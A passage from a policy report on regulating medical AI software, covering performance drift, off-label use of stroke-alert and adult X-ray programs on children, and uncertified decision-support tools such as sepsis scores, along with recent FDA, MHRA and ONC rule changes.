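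Unpredictability is a less reliable test than harm for deciding which products need special monitoring. A locked fracture detector is predictable in that it always gives the same answer for the same X-ray, but its sensitivity can still fall when the hospital changes its X-ray machines. Coleman would leave such a product to general processes, which are mainly case-by-case reports, the method worst at revealing a gradual decline. A better rule might rank products by how much harm a missed case would do and how likely someone is to discover it without special monitoring. A patient whose missed fracture keeps hurting will come back, but a small cancer missed on a screening scan may stay hidden for years.

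*Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* (BMJ Group, 2025) quotes a BMJ editorial that argues for active surveillance using data from routine care, with MAUDE as a supplement. The FDA has begun to fund something similar. ECRI (2026), a non-profit patient safety organisation, announced on 3 December 2026 that it had won an FDA contract to monitor the real-world performance of AI devices. According to *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (Health Data Management, 2026), ECRI is still looking for hospitals to help design the method, and its chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, gave no timetable. ECRI's existing network for reporting device problems now also accepts reports about AI products, and the first have arrived.

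The FDA may have fewer people to act on what ECRI finds. Current and former staff told Reuters about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in the agency's main technical unit for imaging and software left or lost their jobs in early 2025. A government spokesman said the agency was still recruiting and applying the same standards as before.

Schabacker advises hospitals to settle, before they install a product, who has the authority to override a result, to suspend the software across a department, and to decide when it is safe to switch back on. He doubts that requiring a clinician to look at each image offers much protection unless the hospital checks how often those clinicians catch serious errors. The hospital also needs to agree in advance on a threshold for drift, because if a program misses 34 cases where the hospital expected 25, each miss will look ordinary and no doctor will have seen more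 than a few of them.

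## Use of certified AI products beyond their label

A hospital learns little from an agreed drift threshold if its staff use the program for something the regulator never examined. The fifth condition for scope-limited certification is that people keep to a product's stated use, even as it becomes familiar. Regulators have little direct control over this because a certificate binds the company that sells the product, not the doctor who reads the result.

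### Four terms and a hard case for each

| Term | What changes | Who changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Off-label use | The patient, setting or purpose is outside the declared scope | The user |
| Off-label drift | Off-label uses become a larger share of all uses | Users, usually without deciding to |
| Scope creep | The product gains functions or claims that the regulator has not certified | The maker or seller |
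| Performance drift | Accuracy changes although use stays within the scope | Often nobody, because the patients or scanners have changed |

A vague label makes off-label use hard to recognise. *The Need for Informed Use of AI-Enabled Devices in Pediatric Patients* (Nelson, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes a "Doctor X" who has used a chest X-ray program on adults and wants to try it on children. The FDA's record lists adult and paediatric patients but gives no ages, and neither does the user manual. Doctor X asks the manufacturer and learns that the youngest patient in the tests was 12. Running the program on a baby would be on-label, but no evidence would support it. Off-label use can also differ very little from certified use. Lunit INSIGHT CXR, a Korean program that reads chest X-rays, has a European certificate for people aged 14 and over. A hospital that runs it on a boy a month short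 of his 14th birthday is using it off-label, though his chest is hardly different from a 14-year-old's.

Off-label drift may have no clear starting point. Suppose a ward uses a program whose risk score is certified for warning staff that a patient is about to deteriorate. A nurse notices that patients with low scores tend to do well, and begins to check the score when the team discusses who can go home. A year later, the team starts every discharge round with it. The program and the kind of patients are the same, but the staff now rely on the score to decide who can go home, and nobody has tested it for that. A log of how often they opened the program would not show the change.

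The same event can be both off-label use and scope creep. Several companies sell software that looks for blocked brain arteries and sends an alert, with images, to the stroke team's phones. Under the indications for one such product, reproduced in Innolitics' *Brainomix 360 Triage LVO*, the phone images are for information only, and clinicians must look at the full images on a proper viewer before deciding on care. A surgeon who decides from the phone is using the product off-label. But the company built the feature that makes this easy. Under the US rule on intended use, a product's design can be evidence of what its maker intends, so a regulator could also treat the event as scope creep.

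Performance drift is difficult to tell apart from a change in who gets scanned. *Automated detection of hyperdense artery sign on non-contrast CT* tested a stroke program on 159 patients, about two-thirds of whom had a blocked artery, and found that 92% of its alerts were correct. In a group where 30% had a blockage, the same error rates would make about 72% of alerts correct. If a stroke centre began to see more patients with milder symptoms, its alerts would therefore become less reliable even if everyone followed the label. If doctors also began to scan people with ordinary headaches and no suspected stroke, off-label use would cause some of the decline. The hospital would see the share of correct alerts fall in both cases, but doctors would need to change their practice only in the second.

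### Why the law restricts makers more than doctors

In the United States a doctor may use a device off-label, but a company may not advertise it for that use. *Energy-Based Medical Devices in Plastic Surgery*, a study of marketing claims for medical lasers, adds that the doctor's decision should have a sound scientific and medical basis. The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act bars the FDA from interfering when a practitioner uses a legally marketed device on a patient within a legitimate doctor–patient relationship. The FDA judges products for groups of people and cannot foresee every patient's needs. Medical evidence can also support a use before the label covers it, since a company has little reason to pay for a new application for a small group of patients.

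The limit on advertising does not prevent all off-label promotion. The laser study found that online claims varied widely and that plastic surgeons were as likely as other providers to make off-label claims.

British guidance is more explicit about the user's risk. According to MHRA's *Off-label use of a medical device*, anyone who departs from the manufacturer's instructions without its approval does so at their own risk, and they or their employer could face civil claims from injured patients. When no suitable device exists, the clinician should document a risk assessment, review it periodically, tell the patient during the consent procedure and note this in the patient's records.

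The MHRA's examples are mostly physical, such as a vein cannula inserted into an artery. The steps fit software less well. One respondent to a British pilot survey, reported in *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)* (Smith and Ives, 2025), pointed out that a patient who agrees to an X-ray may never learn that a program read it.

Both countries' rules are written for a doctor who considers one patient and decides to depart from the label. But imaging software often runs automatically on every scan it receives. If a hospital connects software certified only for adults to the scanner in its children's ward, the off-label use results from a setting a technician chose once, without a doctor considering each patient. The doctor may still be responsible. *Who Is Responsible and Liable*, from the American College of Radiology (ACR), explains that responsibility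 stays with the radiologist as long as no diagnostic radiology software in the United States is cleared to work autonomously.

### How off-label software differs from off-label drugs

Doctors routinely prescribe drugs off-label, often to patients' benefit. *Regulating the Off-Label Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* (2024), a law journal note, accepts this but doubts that clinicians know enough about AI to make the same judgement about software. A doctor who gives a child an adult drug can reduce the dose and watch for known side effects, but usually has nothing comparable to adjust when running an adult X-ray program on a child. The program also reports its scores in the same format whether or not its training data included anyone of that size.

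Experience with AI also transfers less easily between hospitals than experience with drugs. In European Medical Journal's *Ethical AI in Radiology*, van Leeuwen observes that clinicians would not retest an approved drug in each hospital, yet more than 20 of the 70 Dutch hospitals have fracture-detection software and each tests it locally first. She attributes this to AI's unusual sensitivity to changes in scanners, image processing, algorithms and patients. A colleague's good results with an off-label program may therefore not carry over to another hospital or the next version.

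*Do Specialized Medical LLMs Demand a Radically New Approach*, a commentary on medical language models, argues that many devices can do more than their makers declare, and that regulators already tolerate clinicians using these extra capabilities. This is a fair reply to the view that off-label AI needs an entirely new branch of law, but it is less convincing about whether harm would be detected. A bad reaction to a drug often causes symptoms, while a patient feels no different when a program misses a small tumour.

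### The stroke alerts

The best-documented case concerns software for large vessel occlusion, a blockage of one of the brain's main arteries and a common cause of stroke. Brain tissue dies while the artery stays blocked, so doctors want to find these patients quickly. The FDA cleared the programs only to triage scans of the brain's blood vessels, and a radiologist still has to read every scan. When the software misses a blockage, the patient is not prioritized but should still get a diagnosis.

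In a letter to health care providers dated 11 April 2022, *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion*, the FDA reported that information from real-world use suggested providers "may not be aware of the intended use" of these products. It reminded them that a scan the software does not flag may still contain a blockage, and that some programs do not cover every artery. It warned that diagnosing from the software alone could lead to injury or death.

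The letter is good evidence that the FDA had learned of something that worried it, but the agency did not publish the underlying information or say how many hospitals, doctors or injured patients were involved. Either a handful of reports or widespread misuse could have prompted the letter. The FDA did not withdraw or narrow any clearance, but announced that it was working with manufacturers to make sure providers were informed.

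The way hospitals receive the alerts helps explain misuse. According to ACR (2023), the manufacturers' own apps often send results to the doctors who decide on treatment almost in real time, with little or no warning that the results are only for triage. Those doctors may act before a radiologist has checked the scan. Vivek Bansal, a neuroradiologist quoted in Diagnostic Imaging's *FDA Issues Advisory on Use of AI and Machine Learning*, attributed any over-reliance to teams trying to do the right thing for a patient under time pressure. Tracing small arteries from slice to slice is slow, and it is harder on a smartphone in a bright room.

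An FDA-funded study, *Real-World Performance of Large Vessel Occlusion Artificial Intelligence–Based Computer-Aided Triage* (Kunst et al., 2023), then measured how two of the programs performed on consecutive emergency stroke scans at two American hospitals, each with a different program. It compared the software's results with the original radiology reports, first for the largest arteries (the internal carotid and the first stretch of the middle cerebral artery, called M1). It next added M2, the branches just beyond M1, and finally all the main arteries near the base of the brain.

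| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Scans | 704 | 642 |
| Scans without any result from the software | 79 (11%) | 20 (3%) |
| Sensitivity that the manufacturer reports | 97% | 87.8% |
| Measured sensitivity, internal carotid and M1 | 85.3% | 90.7% |
| Measured sensitivity, with M2 added | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Measured sensitivity, all proximal arteries | 59.9% | 59.4% |

Hospital B's program did about as well in the largest arteries as its manufacturer had reported. Hospital A's did almost 12 points worse than its manufacturer had reported, although the ACR's summary describes both results as similar to the manufacturers' figures. Both programs missed many more blockages beyond those arteries. The reference standard was imperfect because radiologists can also overlook blockages.

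Suppose that 150 of every 1,000 patients scanned for a suspected stroke have a blockage in one of these arteries. At hospital B's sensitivity of 59.4%, the software would flag 89 of them and miss 61. If its specificity stayed at the 97.9% measured in the largest arteries, it would also leave about 832 people without a blockage unflagged, so about one in 15 unflagged scans would be from a patient with a blockage. The 61 missed patients would wait longer if a radiologist read all the scans, and might go untreated if the stroke team took the missing flag to mean there was no blockage.

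Some of those misses may not be the software's failure. Hospital A's manufacturer says its program assesses the internal carotid and middle cerebral arteries. M2 is part of the middle cerebral artery, so a missed M2 blockage looks like a failure within the program's scope unless the company meant only M1. Hospital B's manufacturer published its program's accuracy without specifying the arteries. Van Leeuwen and colleagues warned that when a statement of intended use is incomplete, a doctor can go off-label without any way of knowing it.

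Kunst and colleagues measured the software's accuracy, not the doctors' behaviour. Their figures show how much harm a doctor could do by treating the absence of a flag as an all-clear, but nobody has published how many doctors do so.

Later studies broadly agree that the software is weaker at detecting M2 blockages. *Diagnostic Test Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence in Large Vessel Occlusion* pooled 11 studies and found a sensitivity of 87%, with large differences between studies. *Artificial intelligence in neurovascular surgery*, a 2026 review, cites a multi-centre evaluation that found a sensitivity of 69.2% for M2 blockages and over 87.3% for M1. Companies have begun to extend the scope of their products to match what doctors want. In October 2025, Practical Neurology's *FDA Clears AI Software Tool for Automated Detection of LVOs* reported that the FDA had cleared a program that covers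 M2, while the Brainomix product covers only M1 and the end of the internal carotid. A doctor who changes hospitals could bring habits from a program with wider coverage.

### Adult software and children

Of the groups that AI product labels leave out, researchers have studied children most. Zapotoczny and colleagues found that only 42 of 952 AI devices (4.4%) were specifically labelled for patients under 18, and that ten of 18 clinical areas had no such devices.

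General hospitals, which buy software mainly for adults, also see many children. HealthDay's *Non-Children's Hospitals More Commonly Use Imaging Exposing Children to Ionizing Radiation* reports on a study of about 5.5 million outpatient claims from 2018 and 2019 for children on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Children's hospitals accounted for 53% of the visits and other providers for 47%. The second figure indicates how many children could have adult software used in their care, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

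Laborie, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging*, reviewed 20 studies in which researchers applied adult models to children's images without adapting them. All but two found worse performance. The drop was largest for detecting lung nodules, where sensitivity was 68% to 100% in adults but 26% to 68% in children. Children aged two and under had the worst results in every type of task. The ranges are rough because most of the studies tested selective groups of patients, often from one hospital, and several used images from the same children, but the direction is consistent.

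Using a device within its label is not always safe either. Laborie and colleagues cite a 2024 count of 149 AI devices with a paediatric label, of which only 28 had validation data that included children. Another 22 had data from adults alone, and there was no information for the other 99.

The strongest evidence for off-label use comes from Freiburg, Germany. Agarwal, Rau and colleagues (2025), in *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis*, ran Lunit's program on X-rays from 958 children aged 2 to 14, of whom 200 had a relevant abnormality. Lunit provided technical support. With the cut-off meant for adults, the program found 175 of the 200 and gave 134 false alarms among the other 758. Its AUC was 0.94, as high as that of many products used within their label.

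The program's specificity was 90.3% in children aged 7 to 14 but 74% in those aged 2 to 6, perhaps because it mistook the thymus, a gland that is large in young children, for an enlarged heart. Raising the cut-off from 15 to 44.5 reduced false alarms to about 58 but increased missed cases from 25 to 40. Agarwal and colleagues chose the new cut-off using the same children they tested it on, so results at another hospital would probably be somewhat worse.

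Two images show that when a condition is not among the ten findings the program can name, it reports the closest ones. In a 10-year-old with bone cancer in a rib, it marked the right place but labelled the cancer as consolidation, fibrosis and a nodule, which are all lung findings. In a 4-year-old with a malformation of blood and lymph vessels in the chest wall, it reported fluid around the lung and consolidation. A radiologist would recognise the error, but a doctor alone at night might treat the wrong disease.

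### How often it happens

How often certified AI products are used beyond their label is unknown. For children, the evidence is mostly anecdotes and one general finding about devices of every kind. Becker's Hospital Review's *Most medical devices used in kids are not FDA-approved for pediatric populations* reports the American Academy of Pediatrics' conclusion that most medical and surgical devices doctors use on children are not cleared for pediatric use. Baylor College of Medicine's *Beyond the Label* (2026) calls AI the latest and fastest-growing part of that problem but doesn't count AI use. There also seems to be no published count of how often screening tools are used on people who already have symptoms. The label of the retinopathy program now sold as LumineticsCore excludes patients who report blurred vision, but nobody outside the company and its clinics can tell how many such patients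 are screened with it.

Surveys of how doctors use a particular AI product are rare. *Autonomous artificial intelligence in pediatric radiology* (Thodberg, Thodberg and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey sent to 282 European radiologists about BoneXpert, a program that estimates the maturity of a child's bones. Its makers designed it to replace the radiologist's reading, and the survey asked whether radiologists preferred to use it as an aid instead. Only 97 replied, and they may be the most careful users. Smith and Ives recorded opinions rather than practice, and their 42 respondents were divided over whether clinicians should use AI only for its designed purpose.

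Better data probably exist. The file for each scan normally records the patient's age and the part of the body, so a company or hospital could use these records to count scans outside the label. European manufacturers' safety reports include an estimate of how many people use a device, but most of these reports are not public. Counting scans outside the label would still miss the stroke team's error, because the log does not record whether a missing flag reassured a surgeon or a radiologist read the scan in turn.

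### The case for tolerating it

A strict ban on off-label use would leave some patients without any AI product. Zapotoczny and colleagues found that only seven of 372 companies had gone back to the FDA to extend a device's label to children. Agarwal and colleagues list the obstacles, including a small market, few public image collections and too few specialists to annotate the images. They propose using adult software for children until dedicated products are available. Whitney and colleagues (2026) applied three models of ethical responsibility to off-label imaging AI and likewise concluded that a total ban could deprive patients of real benefits.

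The Freiburg results support a narrower permission than that. They are encouraging for school-age children and for the findings that occurred often enough to measure. But the study included only two collapsed lungs, too few to conclude much, and it excluded babies. It also tested the program only on its own, so it did not test the argument for a stopgap, which is that a tired junior doctor does better with the software than without it.

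### Locks, duties and hospital rules

The most direct remedy is software that refuses inputs outside its scope, as BoneView does. This works well for limits on anything the input file records, such as age, body part or camera. The software cannot check what its output is used for, so it would not stop a surgeon from relying on the absence of a flag.

Locks also create hazards. Sammer (2022), in *AI Was Not Designed for Pediatric Patients*, reports anecdotes from hospitals that ran triage software only on adults. In at least a couple of cases, staff assumed that a child's scan without a flag was normal, when the software had never analysed it. The same confusion could arise at Kunst's hospital A, where 11% of scans had no result. A missing result therefore has to look different from a negative one. Children's scans also wait longer, because adults' flagged scans move ahead of them in the queue.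 Sammer advises hospitals to check how long children's results take.

A second group of proposals would place duties on manufacturers who know their products are being misused. In the United States, such knowledge alone does not change a product's intended use. A company that sells stroke alerts can therefore keep its clearance unchanged even if it knows that many customers treat the alerts as diagnoses, provided it does not encourage them to do so. European law goes further by requiring manufacturers to assess the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. Since the FDA's 2022 letter, it would be hard for manufacturers to argue that they could not foresee the misuse of stroke alerts.

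If a duty began only when a company learned of misuse, companies would have a reason not to look for it. Requiring every maker to count the scans outside its label and report their share would remove that reason and supply the missing rate. The 2024 law journal note proposes replacing FDA guidance with binding rules, with help from the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, and leaving the gaps to the states. State medical boards license doctors, so they can regulate conduct that the FDA is not allowed to. But a board usually acts on a complaint about one doctor and would rarely hear about a setting in a hospital's scanner network.

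That leaves oversight of off-label use to the hospital, which knows who connected the software to which scanner. Whitney and colleagues propose sharing responsibility among developers, health care organisations, clinicians and patients. *Artificial intelligence implementation in pediatric radiology*, a joint statement by several professional societies, proposes safety ratings specific to children, checks when a hospital buys a product, and surveillance afterwards. A hospital could also require a named person to approve and review each off-label connection, much as the MHRA advises clinicians to document a risk assessment.

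Testing the software locally is difficult because a single hospital sees few children with each disease. In 16 months of X-rays at a large university hospital, the Freiburg team found 27 children with fluid around the lung and nine with a nodule. Detecting a five-point fall in sensitivity takes about 250 cases of a disease. A single hospital could therefore reject a program that fails badly in children, but hospitals would have to pool their cases to show that a program works as well in children as in adults.

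Pooled cases could also support an application for a wider label, like the one Gleamer made for BoneView, and the regulator would then examine the use again. But a company whose customers already use its adult product on children gains little from applying. A lock would give the company a commercial reason to apply, since it could not serve those patients until it had the evidence. In the meantime, children would go without the software, including the older ones for whom it seems to work.

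## Software that grows into medical advice without certification

Much of the software that influences medical decisions can't be used off-label because it has no label. It came into hospitals inside the patient record system, or reached the public as a wellness product, and no regulator examined it. Its maker can then add functions one at a time, until a tool that once displayed guidelines recommends a drug, or one that once typed up consultations suggests a diagnosis. This is scope creep from uncertified functions into ones that need certification. A regulator can deal with it only if the law clearly defines what counts as a medical device and somebody notices when a product starts to meet that definition.

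### The four conditions for exemption in US law

Clinical decision support software gives clinicians information or recommendations about a particular patient. In December 2016 Congress excluded some of this software from the legal definition of a device. A function is excluded only if it meets four conditions, which FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains with dozens of examples.

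| Condition | What the software must do | Example that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Use no medical image, no signal from a laboratory test and no pattern from continuous monitoring | Finding a nodule on a CT scan |
| Function | Display, analyse or print medical information, such as a test result or a guideline | Interpreting the trace from a heart monitor |
| Advice | Support a health care professional, or give that person recommendations | Calculating an insulin dose for a patient to take |
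| Review | Let the professional check the basis of a recommendation, so as not to rely mainly on the software | Suggesting follow-up after a mammogram without disclosing which parts of the record it used |

The FDA counts a single blood glucose result as medical information but a continuous monitor's readings as a pattern, so a program can become a device just by taking measurements more often. Programs such as BoneView could never qualify for the exemption from device regulation, because they analyse images.

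The condition that doctors can review the software's recommendations is the hardest to apply. The FDA recommends that makers describe in plain language the intended users and patients, the inputs, the data behind the algorithm and the validation results. Software for urgent decisions fails the condition because the doctor has no time to check the recommendation. People also over-rely on automated suggestions, which is called automation bias, and the FDA expects this to get worse under time pressure.

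The mammogram program in the table lists follow-up options for a decision that is not urgent, and its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites. The FDA treats it as a device only because the developer does not disclose enough about the inputs, the data and the reasons for each recommendation. If the developer disclosed this information, the same program would be exempt, and the FDA would not examine whether its recommendations were good.

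### One recommendation instead of a list

Under guidance issued in 2022, the FDA regarded software as a device if it gave a doctor a single answer instead of a list of options, or a risk score for a specific disease. The agency replaced that guidance on 6 January 2026. It still considers that software giving a single specific answer fails one of the conditions for not being a device, the one concerning advice. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, the FDA now exercises enforcement discretion, meaning it chooses not to enforce rules that legally apply.

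According to examples in the guidance, a maker needs no clearance for a program that predicts a patient's risk of future heart attacks and similar events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and one blood test. If the same program predicts an event in the next 24 hours, it remains a device under FDA oversight.

The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that under the old rule, developers seemed to need a list of options for every situation, even when good practice allowed only one. Adding worse treatments to the list doesn't help a doctor. Critics, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, also argued that the FDA had added conditions that Congress never wrote, partly by reading too much into the plural "recommendations". Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*,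 agree that the FDA has at times been too cautious about low-risk software.

They also wonder whether the agency has put innovation ahead of patient safety, because a risk score that nobody has properly validated can mislead a doctor. The FDA has not defined "clinically appropriate", so the maker decides when only one option is clinically appropriate. That is a medical judgement, and often the one a reviewer would want to test. The time limit is also vague. The FDA tolerates a program that estimates the risk of death 90 days after a lung transplant and regulates one that looks 24 hours ahead, so a maker whose program looks seven days ahead has to guess whether the FDA will regulate it.

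The FDA made the change without asking for public comment. Arnold & Porter's *FDA “Cuts Red Tape” on Clinical Decision Support Software and Wearable Products* (2026) suggests that opponents might be able to challenge the guidance in court for that reason. The law firm also expects companies that paid for FDA review to watch for competitors that make similar claims without it. Gonzalez and Newberger point out that the FDA can withdraw its discretion, so those competitors have no lasting right to the exemption.

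Covington notes that the FDA presented the guidance as being about AI but did not address how AI products could meet the conditions. Xu (2026), in *From “assistant” to “autonomous”*, argues that a large language model cannot genuinely meet the condition on review. Its output comes from word probabilities that no doctor can inspect, and any explanation it writes afterwards is generated the same way. The sources it cites may not exist or may not support its claims. It may also present one confident answer without showing how uncertain that answer is.

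In Xu's invented case, a model recommends the full dose of apixaban, a blood thinner, for an 82-year-old who weighs 58 kg and has poor kidney function, and it makes up guideline text to justify the dose. The patient meets all three criteria for a lower dose, and two would be enough. A busy doctor approves the order and the patient bleeds severely. But a doctor who compared three numbers with the drug's label would have caught the mistake within a minute. The condition concerns the basis of the recommendation, not how the model works, so a language model might meet it when its advice follows a short published rule. Xu's objection is much stronger for a diagnosis drawn from years of notes, because checking the basis could mean reading the notes again.

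### Sepsis and deterioration scores

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection that damages the organs. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), each hour of delay in treatment is associated with a 4% increase in mortality. Epic Systems, which sells health record software to hospitals, offers a model that repeatedly scores inpatients' risk of sepsis and can alert staff. The FDA's guidance lists sepsis alarms as devices because they give a specific diagnosis and support an urgent decision. Hospitals nevertheless adopted the first version of Epic's model without FDA review.

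*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested that version on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model's AUC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. At the threshold the study examined, the model flagged 6,971 stays, of which 843 involved sepsis, and missed another 1,709 sepsis cases. Doctors had failed to give timely antibiotics in only 183 of the cases it caught, so staff would have received about 38 alerts for each patient an alert was likely to help.

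*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that the first version's AUC in outside tests ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. A hospital that relied on the highest figure could have bought a tool that did not work on its own patients.

Epic's deterioration index scores the risk that an inpatient will soon need intensive care or die. Epic built it before the COVID-19 pandemic, and in 2020 hospitals used it on COVID-19 patients before anyone had published an independent test. *Evaluating a Widely Implemented Proprietary Deterioration Index Model among Hospitalized Patients with COVID-19* (Singh, Valley and colleagues, 2021) reports a later test on 392 hospital stays, 103 of which led to intensive care, ventilation or death. The AUC was 0.79. Among the 14% of patients with the highest scores, 74% had one of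 those outcomes, so a very high score was a useful warning. But this group included only 39% of all the patients who had those outcomes, so a lower score gave little reassurance.

The index did better than a sceptic might have predicted on a disease its developers had never seen, but hospitals could not have known that it would. If the index had been a certified device, the new disease would have raised the question of whether these patients fell within its declared scope. Without a certificate, there was no label to define off-label use, and each hospital had to decide for itself whether to trust the score.

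In November 2022, Epic released a second version of the sepsis model, which hundreds of hospitals use. Hospitals train this version on their own patients, whereas the first used the same fixed weights everywhere. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 stays in four large American health systems and found AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92. That is much better than Michigan's 0.63, though the patients and methods differed. Performance still varied widely between institutions, and staff received a great many alerts, only a small share of which were correct. The study recommends that hospitals validate the model locally and silence some alerts.

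As in screening, low prevalence leads to many wrong sepsis alerts. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 inpatients develop sepsis, and a model flags 40 of them along with 95 of the other 950. About 30% of the flagged patients have sepsis. But the model keeps recalculating each patient's risk. If each flagged patient with sepsis sets off two alerts before treatment starts, and each flagged patient without it sets off four before going home, only 80 of 460 alerts, or 17%, are correct. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation* criticises researchers who validate such models on one figure per patient, such as the highest score, because staff respond to alerts throughout the stay.

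Local training also makes certification harder. Two hospitals with "version 2" have different models, so test results from one hospital's model are weak evidence of how the other's will perform. The FDA could authorise the training procedure and set pass marks for each hospital's model through a change control plan, but only if Epic applied.

Scores can also do harm without missing a disease. *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring* describes growing numbers of reports that clinicians have denied patients pain treatment because of their NarxCare opioid risk scores, particularly in marginalised communities, though it does not count the reports. The paper places NarxCare outside device regulation but says users may be unable to review the basis of its scores. If they can't, the software fails one of the four conditions for exemption as decision support, and its exemption is doubtful. Nobody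 has to settle the question until the maker applies for clearance or the FDA takes action.

### A note-taker and a health coach in Britain

Participants in the MHRA's workshop on 5 February 2026 considered two products near this boundary, both built on large language models. The MHRA published their views, described below, without adopting them as policy.

TORTUS listens to a consultation, transcribes it and turns it into clinical notes and letters. Its maker has declared it a class I device, so it needed no outside check. Participants discussed when it would go from documenting to supporting diagnosis, which would probably put it in a higher class. Closer links to the patient record would also make mistakes more serious, since an error in a summary of allergies is worse than most other errors in a note. Even a low error rate affects many people when a product is widely used. If one note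 in 1,000 had a wrong allergy, a service that produced 100,000 notes a week would make that error 100 times a week.

Doctors are supposed to check every note TORTUS writes, but participants worried that the more accurate it proves to be, the less carefully doctors will read its notes. They called this a "reliance bias paradox". The same concern applies to Transpara, but TORTUS also writes the record that the next doctor will rely on.

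Numan, a digital health care provider, offers a health coach called Nu as a wellness tool, not a medical device. The company plans to have Nu explain users' own blood test results. Participants thought the coach would approach the legal boundary for medical devices once it interpreted an individual's medical data, or claimed to manage, diagnose or treat a condition. They also thought that "Walk 10,000 steps", a lifestyle tip for most people, might be medical advice for a patient taking obesity drugs.

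Participants found it easier to name warning signs than to define the boundary between medical and non-medical software. Verbs such as "diagnose", "screen" and "estimate" in a company's statement of purpose suggest a medical device, as do outputs about changing a dose. A name such as "Clinical Companion" implies a medical role that a non-clinical tool lacks the evidence to support. No single word is decisive, and participants also considered who would act on the output.

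Workshop participants preferred technical limits to disclaimers. These limits could include blocking diagnostic answers in a tool that is not for clinicians. Participants also recommended that unregulated chatbots stop giving medical advice, so that users would not switch to them. That might work, but the MHRA's powers depend on whether a product is a device, and participants did not explain who would impose such a ban.

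Another proposal was a "Disqualification Statement", in which the maker of a product near the boundary would publish its reasons for thinking the product is not a device and explain how it prevents new functions from changing that. British makers of non-devices have no legal duty to monitor them after sale, so at present a coach could change considerably before the regulator heard about it. A dated statement would give a buyer or a competitor something to compare with the current product. But it would be voluntary and the MHRA could not enforce it, so the companies that most need to explain themselves might be the least likely to publish one.

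Participants suggested several ways to detect when a product has moved beyond its intended scope. They said makers should read customer reviews as well as their own performance data. Clinicians outside the company could act as "smoke detectors", since members of the public may not know what the product is supposed to do. Participants also suggested a system for reporting out-of-scope use, similar to those for software vulnerabilities, and light oversight of everything used in health care. They also wanted a public campaign to explain that registration as a device is not a mark of quality.

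American rules might treat the same products differently. Covington notes that the FDA has previously regarded clinical documentation tools as administrative support. The FDA's new guidance also extends enforcement discretion to software that summarises a radiologist's written findings and recommends a diagnosis, if a professional reviews the result. A note-taker that began to suggest diagnoses might therefore need reclassification in Britain but no clearance in the United States. The exemption covers only software for professionals, so it would not apply to a coach that explained blood tests to patients.

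The EU defines medical device software more broadly. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that software can count as a device if it does more than store or transmit data, is for the benefit of individual patients and has a medical purpose. The EU's highest court has confirmed that this may include a program that checks a patient's data for drug interactions or excessive doses. The US exempts some such interaction alerts. The paper also finds a difficulty in European law that the MHRA's participants would recognise. The law uses the maker's intention to determine whether software informs a decision or drives it, but the software's actual influence depends on how people behave.

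### Blood pressure as wellness

The workshop's participants wanted a product's actual function to decide its status, but the FDA was giving more weight to the maker's description. In July 2025 it sent a warning letter to WHOOP, whose wristband estimates blood pressure. WHOOP called this a wellness feature, but the FDA said it was a device because blood pressure is inherently associated with diagnosing high or low blood pressure.

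In January 2026, on the same day as the decision support guidance, the FDA revised its policy on wellness products. A non-invasive sensor that estimates blood pressure, oxygen or glucose may now be a wellness product if its maker intends it only for wellness, makes no claims about disease and does not steer users towards particular treatments. Values that resemble clinical ones need validation. Arnold & Porter notes that one of the FDA's new examples strongly resembles the WHOOP product.

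Gonzalez and Newberger welcome the clarity, especially for small companies, which had asked the FDA's permission for features that large technology firms were already selling. But they note that, oddly, the product may tell a user that seeing a health care professional could help, though it may not say that the reading is abnormal. This restriction keeps the product's wording within the wellness category, but someone with dangerously high blood pressure gets a vaguer warning than the device could give.

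### What makers of record software must disclose

Disclosure can partly substitute for certification when software escapes it. ONC (2024), the US office that runs a voluntary certification programme for health record software, added a disclosure requirement to that programme, which certifies the record system but not the accuracy of any medical prediction. From January 2025, a company whose certified system supplied a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, had to give users 31 pieces of information about the tool. These included its output, intended use, out-of-scope use and descriptions of the training and test data, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024). The rule therefore required something close to an intended-use statement for products that no device regulator had reviewed. It also required companies to list uses to avoid, which many certified devices' statements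 leave out.

As of early December 2026, that duty is still formally in force, but it ends on 28 December, when ONC's final rule, HTI-5, takes effect, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*. ONC proposed removing the duty in December 2025 and announced the final rule on 26 October 2026. It moderated other parts of its plan, dropping 14 of the programme's 60 criteria instead of the 34 it had proposed, but it removed the disclosure duty completely. The rule also removes the duty to manage the tools' risks, according to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026).

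Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary on the change, gives ONC's reasons for it: clinicians rarely opened the information during care, compliance was costly enough to discourage investment, and the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination in health care. The estimated saving of $1.55 billion is for all of HTI-5, not just this part.

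The point about clinicians is plausible, since few would read 31 items at a bedside. Most commenters opposed the proposal, and some replied that the real readers were the hospital staff who choose and monitor software. These staff need to know whether developers tested a sepsis model on patients like the hospital's, and they can spend an afternoon finding out.

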